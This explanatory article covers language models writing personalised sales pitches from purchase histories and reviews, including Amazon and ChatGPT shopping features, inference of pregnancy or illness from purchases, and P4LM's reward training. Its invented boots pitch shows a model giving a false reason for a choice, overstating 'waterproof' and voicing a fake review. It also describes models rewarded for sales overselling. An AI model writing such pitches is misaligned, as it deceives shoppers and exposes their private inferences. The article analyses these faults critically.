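# Personalised sales pitches written by language models from purchase histories and reviews

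## What a personalised product pitch is

A personalised product pitch is a short text that recommends a product to one shopper and gives them reasons to want it. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, writes the pitch from information about the product and a record of the shopper. Some research papers call this text an endorsement. Amazon has used machine learning for decades to choose which products to show each customer. Language models now make the wording personal as well, so two people who open the page for the same pair of boots can read different pitches.

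A shop's record of a shopper usually starts with a purchase history, which lists what an account has bought, with dates, prices and returns. The shop uses this and other traces to build a profile, which is whatever its systems store or infer about the shopper, either as text ("hikes with a small child") or as numbers. Personalised text fits the profile of one reader or of a group the reader belongs to. A shop writes generic text for everyone, at comparable quality.

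Take an invented case. An account has bought trail shoes, a rain jacket and a child carrier, and its reviews complain twice about leaks. The carrier was a gift, which the shop does not know. The shop has a pair of boots to offer. They are water-resistant, they weigh 1.2 kg a pair, and they rank first on the shop's list because their maker paid. The pitch reads:

> You hike with your child in the rain, so we chose these waterproof boots for you. They weigh only 1.2 kg, and parents love them.

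In a personalised product pitch, one system usually chooses the product and another writes the text, though the result reads as if an attentive shop assistant had considered the customer and picked the product out.

### Picking the boots and finding the words

The recommender is the system that chooses which products to show. Amazon's store holds over 300 million products, so a recommender on that scale typically narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates and then scores each one. Many recommenders compute the score from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a shopper or a product. The system learns these numbers from past behaviour, so that similar shoppers and products get similar embeddings.

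A toy version describes the account and each product with two numbers: (0.9, 0.2) for the account, (0.8, 0.1) for the boots and (0.1, 0.9) for a kitchen blender. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the boots 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the blender 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the boots rank higher. Real embeddings are much longer, and usually nobody can attach a name like "outdoorsy" to any single number in them, so a score of 0.74 is not yet a reason that anyone could give a customer. When ranking products, a shop can also weigh profit margin, stock levels or, as with the boots, a payment from the manufacturer.

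After the ranking, the shop gives the language model the product's details, some or all of the customer's profile, and an instruction, perhaps to write two friendly sentences. The model can write the pitch without information about the score or the payment, and in the boots example it has neither. It uses the rain jacket, the child carrier and the two complaints about leaks in the profile to write what would have been a fairly good reason for choosing the boots. The wording "So we chose" is therefore false, because that reason played no part in the ranking.

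The writing model is also trained towards a target. A developer can build a reward model, a second model that scores texts, and then adjust the writing model until its texts score higher. The writing model will tend to write more clearly if the reward model was trained on people's judgements of which of two texts was clearer, or to write whatever gets clicks if it was trained on records of what shoppers clicked. The shop may have tuned its recommender to sales or advertising income. The two models' targets need not match, and neither measures whether the boots keep water out.

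In 2024, Amazon announced a system that uses one language model to rewrite product titles and another to check them. According to Amazon, the first model uses a customer's preferences, searches, browsing and purchase history to give prominence to the features that should matter most to them. Someone who regularly searches for gluten-free food will see "gluten-free" placed prominently even if the seller put it at the end of the description. The second model, the evaluator, then checks the result for faults. Mihir Bhanot, Amazon's director of personalization, promises that the descriptions will be accurate. But the two faults he names for the evaluator to catch are being too generic and missing features relevant to the customer. Both are failures to personalise, so a description can avoid them and still be false.

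Some systems both select products and describe them. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT interprets a shopper's request, helps select the products and writes simplified titles and short labels for them. Merchants who sell the same item are ranked separately, based on availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item or is its main seller. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a more thorough feature that spends several minutes compiling a buyer's guide. Its success is measured by the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour or material. This is a sensible measure of product selection, but it doesn't cover the reasons given for each choice, so a guide with a perfect score could still describe its products in slanted terms.

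### Who stands behind the words

A customer review should come from someone who used the product. The line "Parents love them" sounds like a customer review, but a model wrote it, not a parent. If the model had condensed it from fifty reviews by parents, the claim could be traced to a source, though readers could not tell this from the wording. ChatGPT's review summaries can be traced to reviews on public websites, but OpenAI does not verify those reviews. OpenAI also warns that a product label such as "Budget-friendly" may mean that reviewers often mention good value, and that the product may not be the cheapest available.

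An advertisement has a sponsor, who pays for the space and is responsible for the copy. The ads that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026 are a clear example. Each appears below an answer, under a label, with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description, image and link. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes the selection as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Usually, such an auction multiplies each bid by an estimate of the ad's relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. For example, a $4 bid with a relevance of 0.5 (a score of 2.0) beats a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.6 (a score of 1.8). The winner pays $3.60, because $3.60 × 0.5 equals the runner-up's score of 1.8.

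If the user allows it, past chats and memories can influence which ad wins the auction. The auction takes the ad's headline and description into account, so they exist before it starts. Personalisation therefore affects which ad appears but not its wording. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the companion page for users, adds that the ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that an ad does not imply endorsement by OpenAI.

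An explanation of a recommendation gives the reason the system picked an item, such as "because you bought a rain jacket". A dull explanation can still be good, as long as it is accurate about the system.

A model-written pitch can resemble any of these. The boots text is advertising, since the maker paid for the rank. It is also phrased as an explanation ("so we chose") and ends with something that sounds like a review. But "endorsement" is a slightly flattering name for it, because the model has never worn the boots and nobody who has vouches for the text. People ordinarily give an endorsement some weight because the endorser has experience of the product or a reputation to lose.

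### What an explanation is for

Researchers were asking what explanations should achieve long before language models wrote them. In a 2007 survey of explanations in recommender systems, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff distinguished seven aims. The right-hand column applies each aim to the boots.

| Aim | Meaning | What it would ask of the boots pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system reached its choice | Mention the maker's payment |
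| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Let the shopper strike out the child carrier |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | Avoid errors the shopper will notice |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Write "water-resistant", and explain what that means in heavy rain |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Write whatever sells the boots |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Keep to the few facts that matter |
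| Satisfaction | Make the system pleasant to use | Write in a friendly, readable way |

A pitch can be judged on its persuasiveness and its effectiveness. A shop can measure persuasiveness by sales, or by asking how much the text raises a shopper's opinion of the product. A text is effective if that opinion stays about the same once the shopper has used the product, so measuring effectiveness requires asking again after use. For example, a shopper might read that a pair of boots is "waterproof", expect to rate them 4.5 out of 5, buy them, and rate them 2.5 after a wet weekend. The text was persuasive, but it misled the shopper by two points. If the text had called the boots water-resistant and fine for showers, the shopper might have expected a 3 and kept looking. That would be better for someone who has already complained twice about leaks, but the honest text would count as a failure if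 the shop measured only sales.

If the boots suit the reader, an accurate and enthusiastic pitch serves both aims. A shop that relies on repeat custom also has reason to avoid returns and disappointed buyers. The aims conflict mainly when the product is a poor match. Paid ranking makes poor matches more likely, since a product can then reach the top without being the best fit. If the writing model is rewarded only for sales, that reward does not discourage it from overselling such products.

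Amazon promotes its feature Help Me Decide as a way to settle on a product "with just one tap", for people who have looked at several similar items and bought none. This helps tired shoppers, but it also gives them less time to notice that a claim in the pitch, such as "waterproof", is missing from the specification.

Amazon says customers can ask its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, what it has on file about them, and can update details such as family members, pets and dietary needs. Such controls help only shoppers who suspect a mistake, and personalised text makes mistakes easier to notice than a product ranking does. Someone without children who reads "you hike with your child" learns that the shop has drawn a wrong conclusion. If that conclusion were only encoded in an embedding, it would keep affecting recommendations without the shopper seeing it.

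### Which shops and assistants do this

Amazon's Help Me Decide, which PPC Land dates to 23 October 2025, comes closest to the boots case. It analyses a customer's browsing, searches, shopping history and preferences and recommends one product, with an upgrade and a budget option for those who want alternatives. It then explains the choice by describing relevant features, drawing on customer reviews and setting out how the product fits the customer's previous purchases. In Amazon's example, a customer looking at tents has also browsed for cold-weather sleeping bags in adult and children's sizes, looked at large camping stoves and bought hiking boots for children. The feature may then suggest an all-season, four-person tent for the whole family's upcoming adventure. Both the family and the adventure are inferred, much as the hiking child is inferred from the carrier.

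Help Me Decide was available to millions of US customers at its launch. A related feature, "Why you might like this", appears on some product pages and explains why an item may suit the customer's shopping preferences. Amazon listed it among the assistant's functions in October 2026. Amazon states that Help Me Decide and the rewritten titles use purchase history to generate product text. The boots case also uses the shopper's own reviews, which Amazon's descriptions of those two features do not list among the inputs. Help Me Decide draws on customers' reviews of the product on offer.

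Alexa for Shopping opened to US customers in May 2026. It combines Amazon's earlier assistant, Rufus, with the general assistant Alexa+, and uses shopping history, preferences and conversations from both. Rufus already remembered such details. According to Amazon, if a customer had mentioned two sons who love sports, Rufus would take them into account when suggesting holiday gifts. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the assistant reached Germany and Austria on 12 November 2026 and can consider earlier orders there. *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026), published days later, describes the French launch of an assistant that learns its users' habits.

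More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to October 2026, according to the company figures in Constantin (2026), *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that US customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who do not. Neither number measures personalised pitches. Many of those customers will have used the assistant for other things, such as tracking a parcel, and people who place big orders may be more likely to use it.

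Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, is a less direct case. In January 2026 it gained a feature called Personal Intelligence, which can draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos. For shopping, AI Mode considers the types of items a person buys and where, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. Engadget's *AI Mode in Google search can now pull context* gives the example of suggesting clothes from a brand the user has bought before. It also reports Google's warning that the feature may misread context or connect unrelated topics. Both sources describe which items AI Mode suggests. Because AI Mode answers in prose, its wording probably changes with the user's profile too, but this is a guess.

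In *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, Stein (2026) announced on 23 November that users could connect Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode. Only the Wallet connection began rolling out that day (Newsroom America, *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers*, 2026), and Google said people could use it to trim everyday spending and get more out of credit card rewards. Drive and Gemini were to follow within weeks, and an icon showing which personal context shaped an answer was due "soon". A month earlier, Google had changed its privacy policy so that insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads in AI Mode (Osmundson, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, 2026). The policy permits this use of personal data, but it isn't evidence that any ad has yet been worded for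 one reader.

OpenAI personalises product text from a different source. ChatGPT's shopping results draw on the user's request, custom instructions and memory, which stores details from earlier conversations. OpenAI does not list purchase history among these sources. The buyer's guides work the same way. OpenAI gives the example that if ChatGPT has learned that someone is into gaming, it can take that into account when helping them find a laptop. The profile therefore holds what people have told ChatGPT, which may include purchases they mentioned. This could change as shops start to deal with users through ChatGPT, because shops have their own order records. *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, published on 10 November 2026, announced a beta in which eligible US online shops can do this through Business Agents.

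Meta reports that shopping is already the top use of its agent, Muse, but that doesn't show whether Muse writes from anyone's purchase history. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026. Constantin reports that Jassy argues for Amazon's own assistant on the grounds that it already has the customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details. An outside agent would have to get the purchase history from the shopper or write its pitch without it.

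## What purchase histories and reviews reveal about a shopper

Most rows in a purchase history are mundane, but even a few allow guesses about the shopper. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, print some from one US account: a $23.07 iPhone 8 case in January 2018, a book on transcendental meditation in February, a $5.99 card reader in April and a women's deodorant in June. Each row lists the date, price, title, product code and category. The account holder probably owns an iPhone 8, may be curious about meditation, and perhaps takes card payments for a small business. A woman probably uses the deodorant, though she may not be the person who ordered it.

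### What each kind of record adds

Product categories alone reveal a lot about a shopper. Berke and colleagues told their models only whether each customer had bought from each of 1,619 categories, not how often, and the models still predicted gender and age fairly well. Prices suggest a shopper's budget, especially when someone keeps choosing the cheapest or most expensive version of the same thing. In *PAARS* (2025), a system that simulates shoppers, a language model infers from real searches, views and purchases how sensitive a customer is to price and how much they rely on reviews or brand reputation.

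Repeat purchases help distinguish a habit from a one-off. A pack of nappies every three weeks suggests a baby at home, while a single pack could be for a visiting niece. Timing matters too. *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* takes the records of 1,306 bank customers and adds measures of how variable, persistent and bursty their spending is. Some purchases also reveal more in combination. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, give the example of baby formula, nappies and a crib bought in the same period, which point to a recent birth far more strongly than any one of them.

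Reviews often explain why a person bought something, which a purchase history does not. A shopper who writes that a jacket "leaked at the seams on the second walk with my son" has revealed a complaint, a use for the jacket, a family member and a phrase that a pitch could echo. People also reveal things in passing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an online comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". The language model GPT-4 inferred from it that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

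### Three ways to hand the data to the model

The simplest way to give a model a shopper's history is to paste the raw records into the prompt, the text that the model receives. This preserves titles, dates and the shopper's own words, unless the history is so long that the system has to cut it. The median account in Berke and colleagues' sample had 291 purchases over about five years, and the largest had 5,415. The model also has to find the few records that matter for selling, say, a pair of boots. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that processing the records once costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent per customer, or $10,000 to $100,000 for a bank with tens of millions of customers. The bank has to pay again when the histories change.

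A shop can instead have a model write a summary and reuse it. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model must explain the "psychological drivers" and "latent needs" behind the products in 200 to 300 words, rather than just list them. It must also use cautious phrases such as "I seem to be" and write in the first person, as if the shopper were speaking. Using the first person seems to me unwise for record-keeping, because a later model given the sentence "I enjoy hiking with my child" has no way to determine whether the shopper ever wrote it.

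In *You Are What You Bought*, Shi, Fei and colleagues (2025) reduce shoppers' purchase histories to ready-made labels such as "Busy Parents" and "Bargain Hunters". They estimate that relabelling 10 million customers every month with GPT-4 would cost about $2.4 million a year, so their method has the model label a small sample and then extends those labels to other customers with similar purchases.

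Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured how much summarising purchase histories affects predictions of shoppers' traits. Their system asks a model once what each common purchase suggests about its buyer, applies the answer to everyone who made that purchase, and groups the answers into 76 tags. They compared the resulting profiles with raw histories using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has a trait above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across ten traits, both scored 0.61. For pregnancy, raw histories scored 0.82 and the profiles 0.78, probably because the tags lose detail about the specific products that indicate a pregnancy.

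More detail about a shopper does not always improve a model's predictions. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model to forecast clicks on an advertisement for a jelly product. The forecasts got worse when the researchers added personality and occupation to plain demographic descriptions. This is only weak evidence, because the study covered one campaign with five audience groups and used no purchase histories.

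An embedding is compact and takes little compute to compare with other embeddings, but it discards the original words. Shi and colleagues point out that embeddings are as hard for language models to interpret as they are for people, so a writing model needs special training to use them.

### How much a correlation says about one person

Personality is hard to infer from purchases because products aren't labelled by personality trait. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) matched two million bank transactions to questionnaires from 2,193 users of a British money app. They trained a conventional statistical model, not a language model, on a year of spending and tested it on people left out of the training data. Its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.15 on average for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness,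 extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and at 0.33 for materialism.

A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are no help, and 1 means that they line up perfectly with the scores. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for, which is about 2% at 0.15 and 11% at 0.33. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.15 correctly place about 55 people in 100 above or below the middle of the scale, and those with a correlation of 0.33 about 61, compared with 50 for a coin toss. An advertiser with a million customers can make money from predictions this accurate, but they are a very weak basis for telling one customer that they love luxury.

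The result is weak partly because the questionnaires were short, and correcting for their noise raises the Big Five figure to 0.21. Across all seven traits in the study, spending reached 0.19, compared with 0.11 for age and gender alone, but age and gender were better at predicting agreeableness.

People's writing seems to reveal more about their personality than their purchases do. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports earlier work by Peters and Matz, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five personality traits from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because people use social media to present themselves, while much of their spending goes on bills, groceries and other people. Product reviews probably fall in between, since people write them in public but mostly about the product.

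Facts such as age and sex are easier to infer than personality. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. However, the researchers chose forums likely to contain personal details, and they judged the guesses against their own readings of the profiles. The result shows that a 2023 model could match a careful human reader on details such a reader could find, but the 85.5% figure can't be extended to the general public.

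*SocialMaze* (2025) asks language models to guess reviewers' age group and gender from product reviews. But the reviews were themselves written by language models playing invented customers, so a high score may only mean that the model that guesses and the model that wrote the reviews share the same stereotypes.

### Pregnancy, illness and money trouble

The best recent test on real shoppers uses a public dataset of US Amazon purchase histories from people who also answered a survey. Mitsuhashi and colleagues had a language model read the raw histories, without training it on any survey answers. Berke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on four fifths of the accounts in the same dataset. The table gives the AUC for each.

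| Survey answer | Language model, raw history | Trained classifier, categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 0.82 | not tested |
| Had a child | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wheelchair use | 0.72 | not tested |
| Diabetes | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Regular marijuana use | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Regular cigarette use | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Lost a job | 0.50 | not tested |
| Divorced | 0.49 | not tested |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues kept only shoppers who reported at least one of the study's ten traits. Still, the gap on smoking is large. A classifier can learn from the data which small, unobvious purchases correlate with a trait. For example, Berke and colleagues found that buying pickles made it more likely that a customer was white. A language model that reasons from what products are for will notice an obvious clue such as a crib, but may well miss a correlation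 like the one with pickles.

Even an AUC of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks. The survey asked about 2021 and the purchases run from 2018 to 2022, so the model's data could include purchases made after the birth. Pregnancy is also rare. If 300 of 10,000 shoppers are pregnant, and the scores of pregnant and other shoppers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of the pregnant shoppers also flags about one in ten of the others, giving the shop 150 correct names and about 970 wrong ones.

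Mitsuhashi and colleagues also had the model estimate how likely each tag was to be true. Among the shoppers they could check for the pregnancy tag, 34 had reported a pregnancy and 205 had not, though some of the 205 may have been pregnant in another year. Nearly all of the model's estimates were high, so they did not reliably separate the two groups.

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how Target used purchase histories to predict pregnancy. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, studied women on the shop's baby registry and found about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and zinc supplements, that together yielded a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. The article also tells the well-known story of a father who complained to a Target store near Minneapolis about the baby coupons it sent his teenage daughter, and later apologised because she was pregnant. That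 story is less well supported, since its source is one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target said that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies, but did not identify any.

*Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) quotes Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to present the project at a conference in 2010. Siegel calls the link between the score and the girl's coupons unsubstantiated. An essay in the AI Incident Database, *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), adds that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, and that one correct prediction does not show how often the score was wrong.

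According to an executive whom Duhigg quotes, Target learned that some women reacted badly, so it put lawn mowers next to the nappies to make the baby offers look random. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, gives a less sinister explanation, which is that Target knew many recipients weren't pregnant. Either way, a written pitch that mentions the baby would reveal a guess that the mixed booklet left unstated.

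A single purchase can reveal an illness. Berke and colleagues found that households that bought a sharps container, a bin for used needles, had more than seven times the odds of diabetes. Other guesses rest on much weaker evidence. The model in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' study inferred from the purchase of a personal-development workbook that the buyer had "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey", and put the likelihood at 45%. The researchers deliberately left sexual orientation out of their categories, but free-text guesses like this one are harder to restrict than a list of categories.

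Amazon purchases did not reveal job losses at all in this test. Bank records might, since a bank can see when wages stop. Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that a major Japanese bank already uses their system to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing, but they give no accuracy figures. Gladstone and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their money on bank charges tended to rate their self-control lower. They warn that firms could use such predictions to aim gambling advertisements at the people least able to resist them.

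### How a gift turns into a child

Many errors come from assuming that one account is one person. The health questions in the Amazon survey covered the whole household and anyone who shared the account. When Berke and colleagues looked only at people who lived alone and didn't share their account, the AUC rose from about 0.90 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.61 to 0.82 for diabetes, but fell for marijuana. The diabetes figure is uncertain because only 61 people in that group had the condition, and the test covered just a fraction of them.

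Purchase histories can also reflect interests the shopper no longer has. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system ignores purchase dates, so a crib bought in 2018 can still suggest a new baby in 2022. Reviews have a different bias. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) studied more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms and found that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post one. If the same holds across one person's purchases, a shop is more likely to get a review of a jacket that leaked than of one that was fine.

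Gifts are difficult to interpret because they are genuine purchases that may reflect the recipient rather than the buyer. For a children's picture book, the same system returned "household with one or more young children under age 6", with a likelihood of 85%, and ticked "yes" for having children. An aunt who bought the book as a gift would get the same description. The system can handle a gift when the product makes it obvious, as when it inferred from a baby-registry purchase that a friend or relative of the buyer had just had a child.

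The child carrier in the boots example gives no such clue. The purchase history has one row for it. A model told to be cautious when summarising the account might write "I seem to be a parent who enjoys hiking with a young child". The writing model then receives that summary with a request for two friendly sentences. It drops "seem to be", since hedging sounds odd in a sales pitch, and writes "You hike with your child in the rain".

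That sentence also combines several guesses. If 80% of people who buy a carrier have a small child, 70% of those take the child hiking, and 60% of those go out in the rain, the whole sentence is true for only about 34% of buyers. These numbers are invented, and fairly generous. A gift-wrap order or an unfamiliar delivery address might have indicated that the carrier was a gift. The writing model could also have left out the child and mentioned only the two complaints about leaks, which the shopper did write.

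## How a language model is trained to write the pitch

The simplest way to turn a profile and a product into a pitch is to ask a general-purpose language model for one. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no extra training, to write a separate text for every combination of user and item. The study compares three kinds of text that mention sustainability, whose prompts differ in a single sentence. A shop could make a similar change to its prompt in an afternoon, so that all its pitches favour greener products, or more expensive ones.

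The shop's prompt limits what the model can truthfully write. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, tried 18 prompts with a film recommender that follows links between films. In one example, the system recommends *Dark Water* because the user has watched *Interstellar* and both are dramas. Some prompts included this chain of links, which lets a model report the real reason, thin as it is, but others left it out, so the model had to find a plausible reason elsewhere, as it did for the boots. Wardatzky and colleagues had 216 people and 14 language models rate a range of these texts, and they warn that neither people nor models reliably notice content that isn't factual.

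A shop can also shortlist the features to stress before the model writes anything. The system in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores each product feature by how well it sells to buyers in general, then adjusts the score by how much the individual buyer cares about it. The language model receives the features that do well on both measures and chooses which to emphasise. For the boots, the two complaints about leaks would move water resistance up the list, and the low weight might drop off it. The study mostly used surveys to find out what buyers cared about, but a real advertiser could estimate this from cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

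Part of the improvement from such prompts comes from asking for more engaging text, not from tailoring it to the shopper. In *GRAVITY* (2025), Dey, Rosa and colleagues had a small language model rewrite book descriptions for 400 Amazon reviewers. GPT-4o, given a description of the reader, then compared each rewrite with the original. When the prompt asked only for a more engaging text, GPT-4o preferred the rewrite 63.5% of the time. Adding a summary of the reader raised this to 72%, and adding the reader's most relevant past reviews raised it to 75.5%, so the generic prompt achieved just over half of the best prompt's gain over the 50% expected by chance.

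### Treating a review as a reason

Before general models could write on request, researchers trained generators on reviews. Each training example consists of a shopper, a product and the review the shopper wrote, and the generator learns to predict the review from the other two. It can then take a product the shopper has never bought and write the review they would supposedly leave. The method probably caught on because shops hold millions of reviews, and the alternative is paying people to write sample explanations.

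*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of models that write these pitches. Att2Seq used a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. NRT learned to predict the star rating as well as the text. PETER switched to a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and PEPLER started from a language model that could already write. XRec, from 2024, connects shopper and product embeddings to a much larger language model, but the example explanations used to train it are still based on reviews.

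Sani and colleagues object that a review records a customer's opinion, whereas an explanation should give the system's reason for recommending the product. The review is also written after the recommendation. If a customer writes in March that their boots "kept me dry all winter", that cannot be why the shop recommended them in October. A model trained on such sentences will tend to write as if someone had worn the boots.

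The samples that Sani and colleagues print are discouraging. One of PETER's explanations for a film begins "i'm not a big fan of mel gibson". For a hotel guest who had praised the boat trip into town, PETER and PEPLER both produced "the pool is nice". PETER's hotel explanations were also repetitive, with about 8 different sentences per 100, compared with 98 in the real reviews.

Sani and colleagues' alternative, FIRE, still uses reviews, but only as evidence of what customers need and what products offer. A fairly simple statistical model uses those needs and features to predict whether a customer will like a product. A standard technique called SHAP then calculates how much each need or feature raised or lowered the prediction, and a language model writes the explanation from the most influential ones. On Amazon films and television, FIRE's explanations matched the need in the customer's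 own review 57% of the time, compared with 24% for PETER. This test is slightly awkward for Sani and colleagues because it again treats the review as the correct answer. And if a manufacturer had paid for a product's rank, FIRE's explanation could not mention the payment unless it was one of the inputs to the prediction.

### How P4LM reads a customer it has no words for

A developer can also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write pitches that score higher on chosen qualities. *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes P4LM, a Google system trained this way.

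P4LM recommends films and uses star ratings instead of a purchase history. The ratings come from MovieLens, a public dataset in which 162,541 people rated 62,423 films. PaLM2-L, a large Google language model of the time, wrote nearly all the text. It wrote a plot for each film, sample pitches for particular viewers, and a ten-point description of each viewer's tastes, inferred from up to five films they had rated highly and up to five they hadn't.

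P4LM takes the plot as ordinary text but the viewer only as an embedding, which a language model cannot use directly. An adapter, here a small three-layer network, converts the embedding into the kind of numbers the model uses for words. In the boots example, the adapter would turn the account's embedding (0.9, 0.2) into a longer list, which the model could process alongside the words of the product description, rather like an extra word meaning "this customer". P4LM has one adapter for viewers and one for films.

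The adapters need training of their own. Jeong and colleagues trained the model to produce a film's plot from the film's embedding, and a description of a viewer's tastes from the viewer's embedding. They first trained only the adapters, keeping the language model frozen, and then trained everything together. A new adapter has random settings, so it outputs noise at first, and a language model trained alongside it has to adapt to that noise. Jeong and colleagues report that training both from the start worked less well.

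The model also learned to imitate PaLM2-L's sample pitches. But the plot alone predicts most of the words in a pitch, so a model can imitate the samples quite well while ignoring the embeddings, and every viewer then gets much the same text. To prevent this, Jeong and colleagues added four rewards.

### Four rewards and a penalty

For the precision reward, a classifier estimates how likely it is that the pitch follows from the product description, a test known as textual entailment. "Waterproof" does not follow from "water-resistant", so the boots pitch should score badly. Jeong and colleagues point out that a text can earn a high score by copying the description or by saying almost nothing. For example, a pitch that says only "These are boots" should score well.

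For the appeal reward, a language model read pairs of pitches and picked the more convincing one in each. A reward model then learned to score pitches so that the scores agreed with those choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores of pitches A and B. With scores of 2 and 1, A should win about 73% of the time, and with equal scores 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a negative score is not bad in itself. (The preprint has the losing pitch's score on top of the fraction, but this must be a slip, because the training rule printed after it matches the standard formula.)

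The personalisation reward uses the same formula, but its reward model also receives the embeddings of the viewer and the film. In the basic design, each training pair contains a pitch written for the viewer and the film's plain description, and the pitch is always labelled as the better text.

Preference relevance measures whether the pitch talks about things that matter to the viewer. The system finds the statements about the viewer's tastes that are closest in meaning to the film's description, then measures how close the pitch is to those statements. For the boots, it would pick "complains about leaks" over "likes strong coffee". Closeness in meaning is a loose measure, though, and "keeps the rain out" and "lets the rain in" may well get similar scores because they share a topic.

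The total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 2.0 × precision + 0.1 × appeal + 1.0 × personalisation + 1.0 × preference relevance

Jeong and colleagues found these weights by trying out combinations. The weights alone don't show which score matters most, because the four scores are on different scales. Precision runs from 0 to 1, so even with a weight of 2.0 it can add at most 2 points. The average personalisation score ranged from −12.28 to −0.77 across the models in the study. If training used the same scales as the published results, 2 points of extra personalisation would make up for a pitch going from fully supported by the description to completely unsupported.

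The last part of the design is a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = reward − β × log(p_new / p_old)

In this formula, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write this exact pitch, p_old is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a pitch ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.23. Without a penalty, the model could drift into odd phrasing that the reward models happen to score highly. The penalty only keeps P4LM close to the original model, so any tendency the original has to exaggerate can remain.

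### What the reward models and the raters made of it

Jeong and colleagues tested P4LM on 200 pairs of viewers and films kept out of training. They compared it with PaLM2-L, which received the plot, a written description of the viewer and a detailed prompt, and with a small model trained on the embeddings and sample pitches by imitation alone.

| Model | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal | Preference relevance |
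|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-L, prompted | 0.57 | −8.70 | −1.84 | 93.22 |
| Imitation only | 0.54 | −12.28 | −0.83 | 93.14 |
| P4LM | 0.71 | −5.94 | 3.45 | 90.94 |

P4LM did best on three of the four measures. But the scores came from the reward models used to train it, so some advantage over the other two models was almost guaranteed. Its precision figure is the average of the classifier's estimates for whole pitches. This differs from statement precision, so the figure does not mean that 71% of P4LM's claims were true.

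The precision score compares the pitch only with the plot that PaLM2-L wrote, not with the real film. Jeong and colleagues give a pitch for *Terminator 2* as an example of high precision. In PaLM2-L's plot, humans send an experienced soldier back in time to protect the boy John Connor, so P4LM's pitch has a human soldier, Kyle Reese, protecting him. In the actual film, the protector is a reprogrammed machine, which the imitation-trained model got right from its general knowledge. Similarly, if a manufacturer's description wrongly called the boots waterproof, a pitch that repeated the claim would get full marks for precision.

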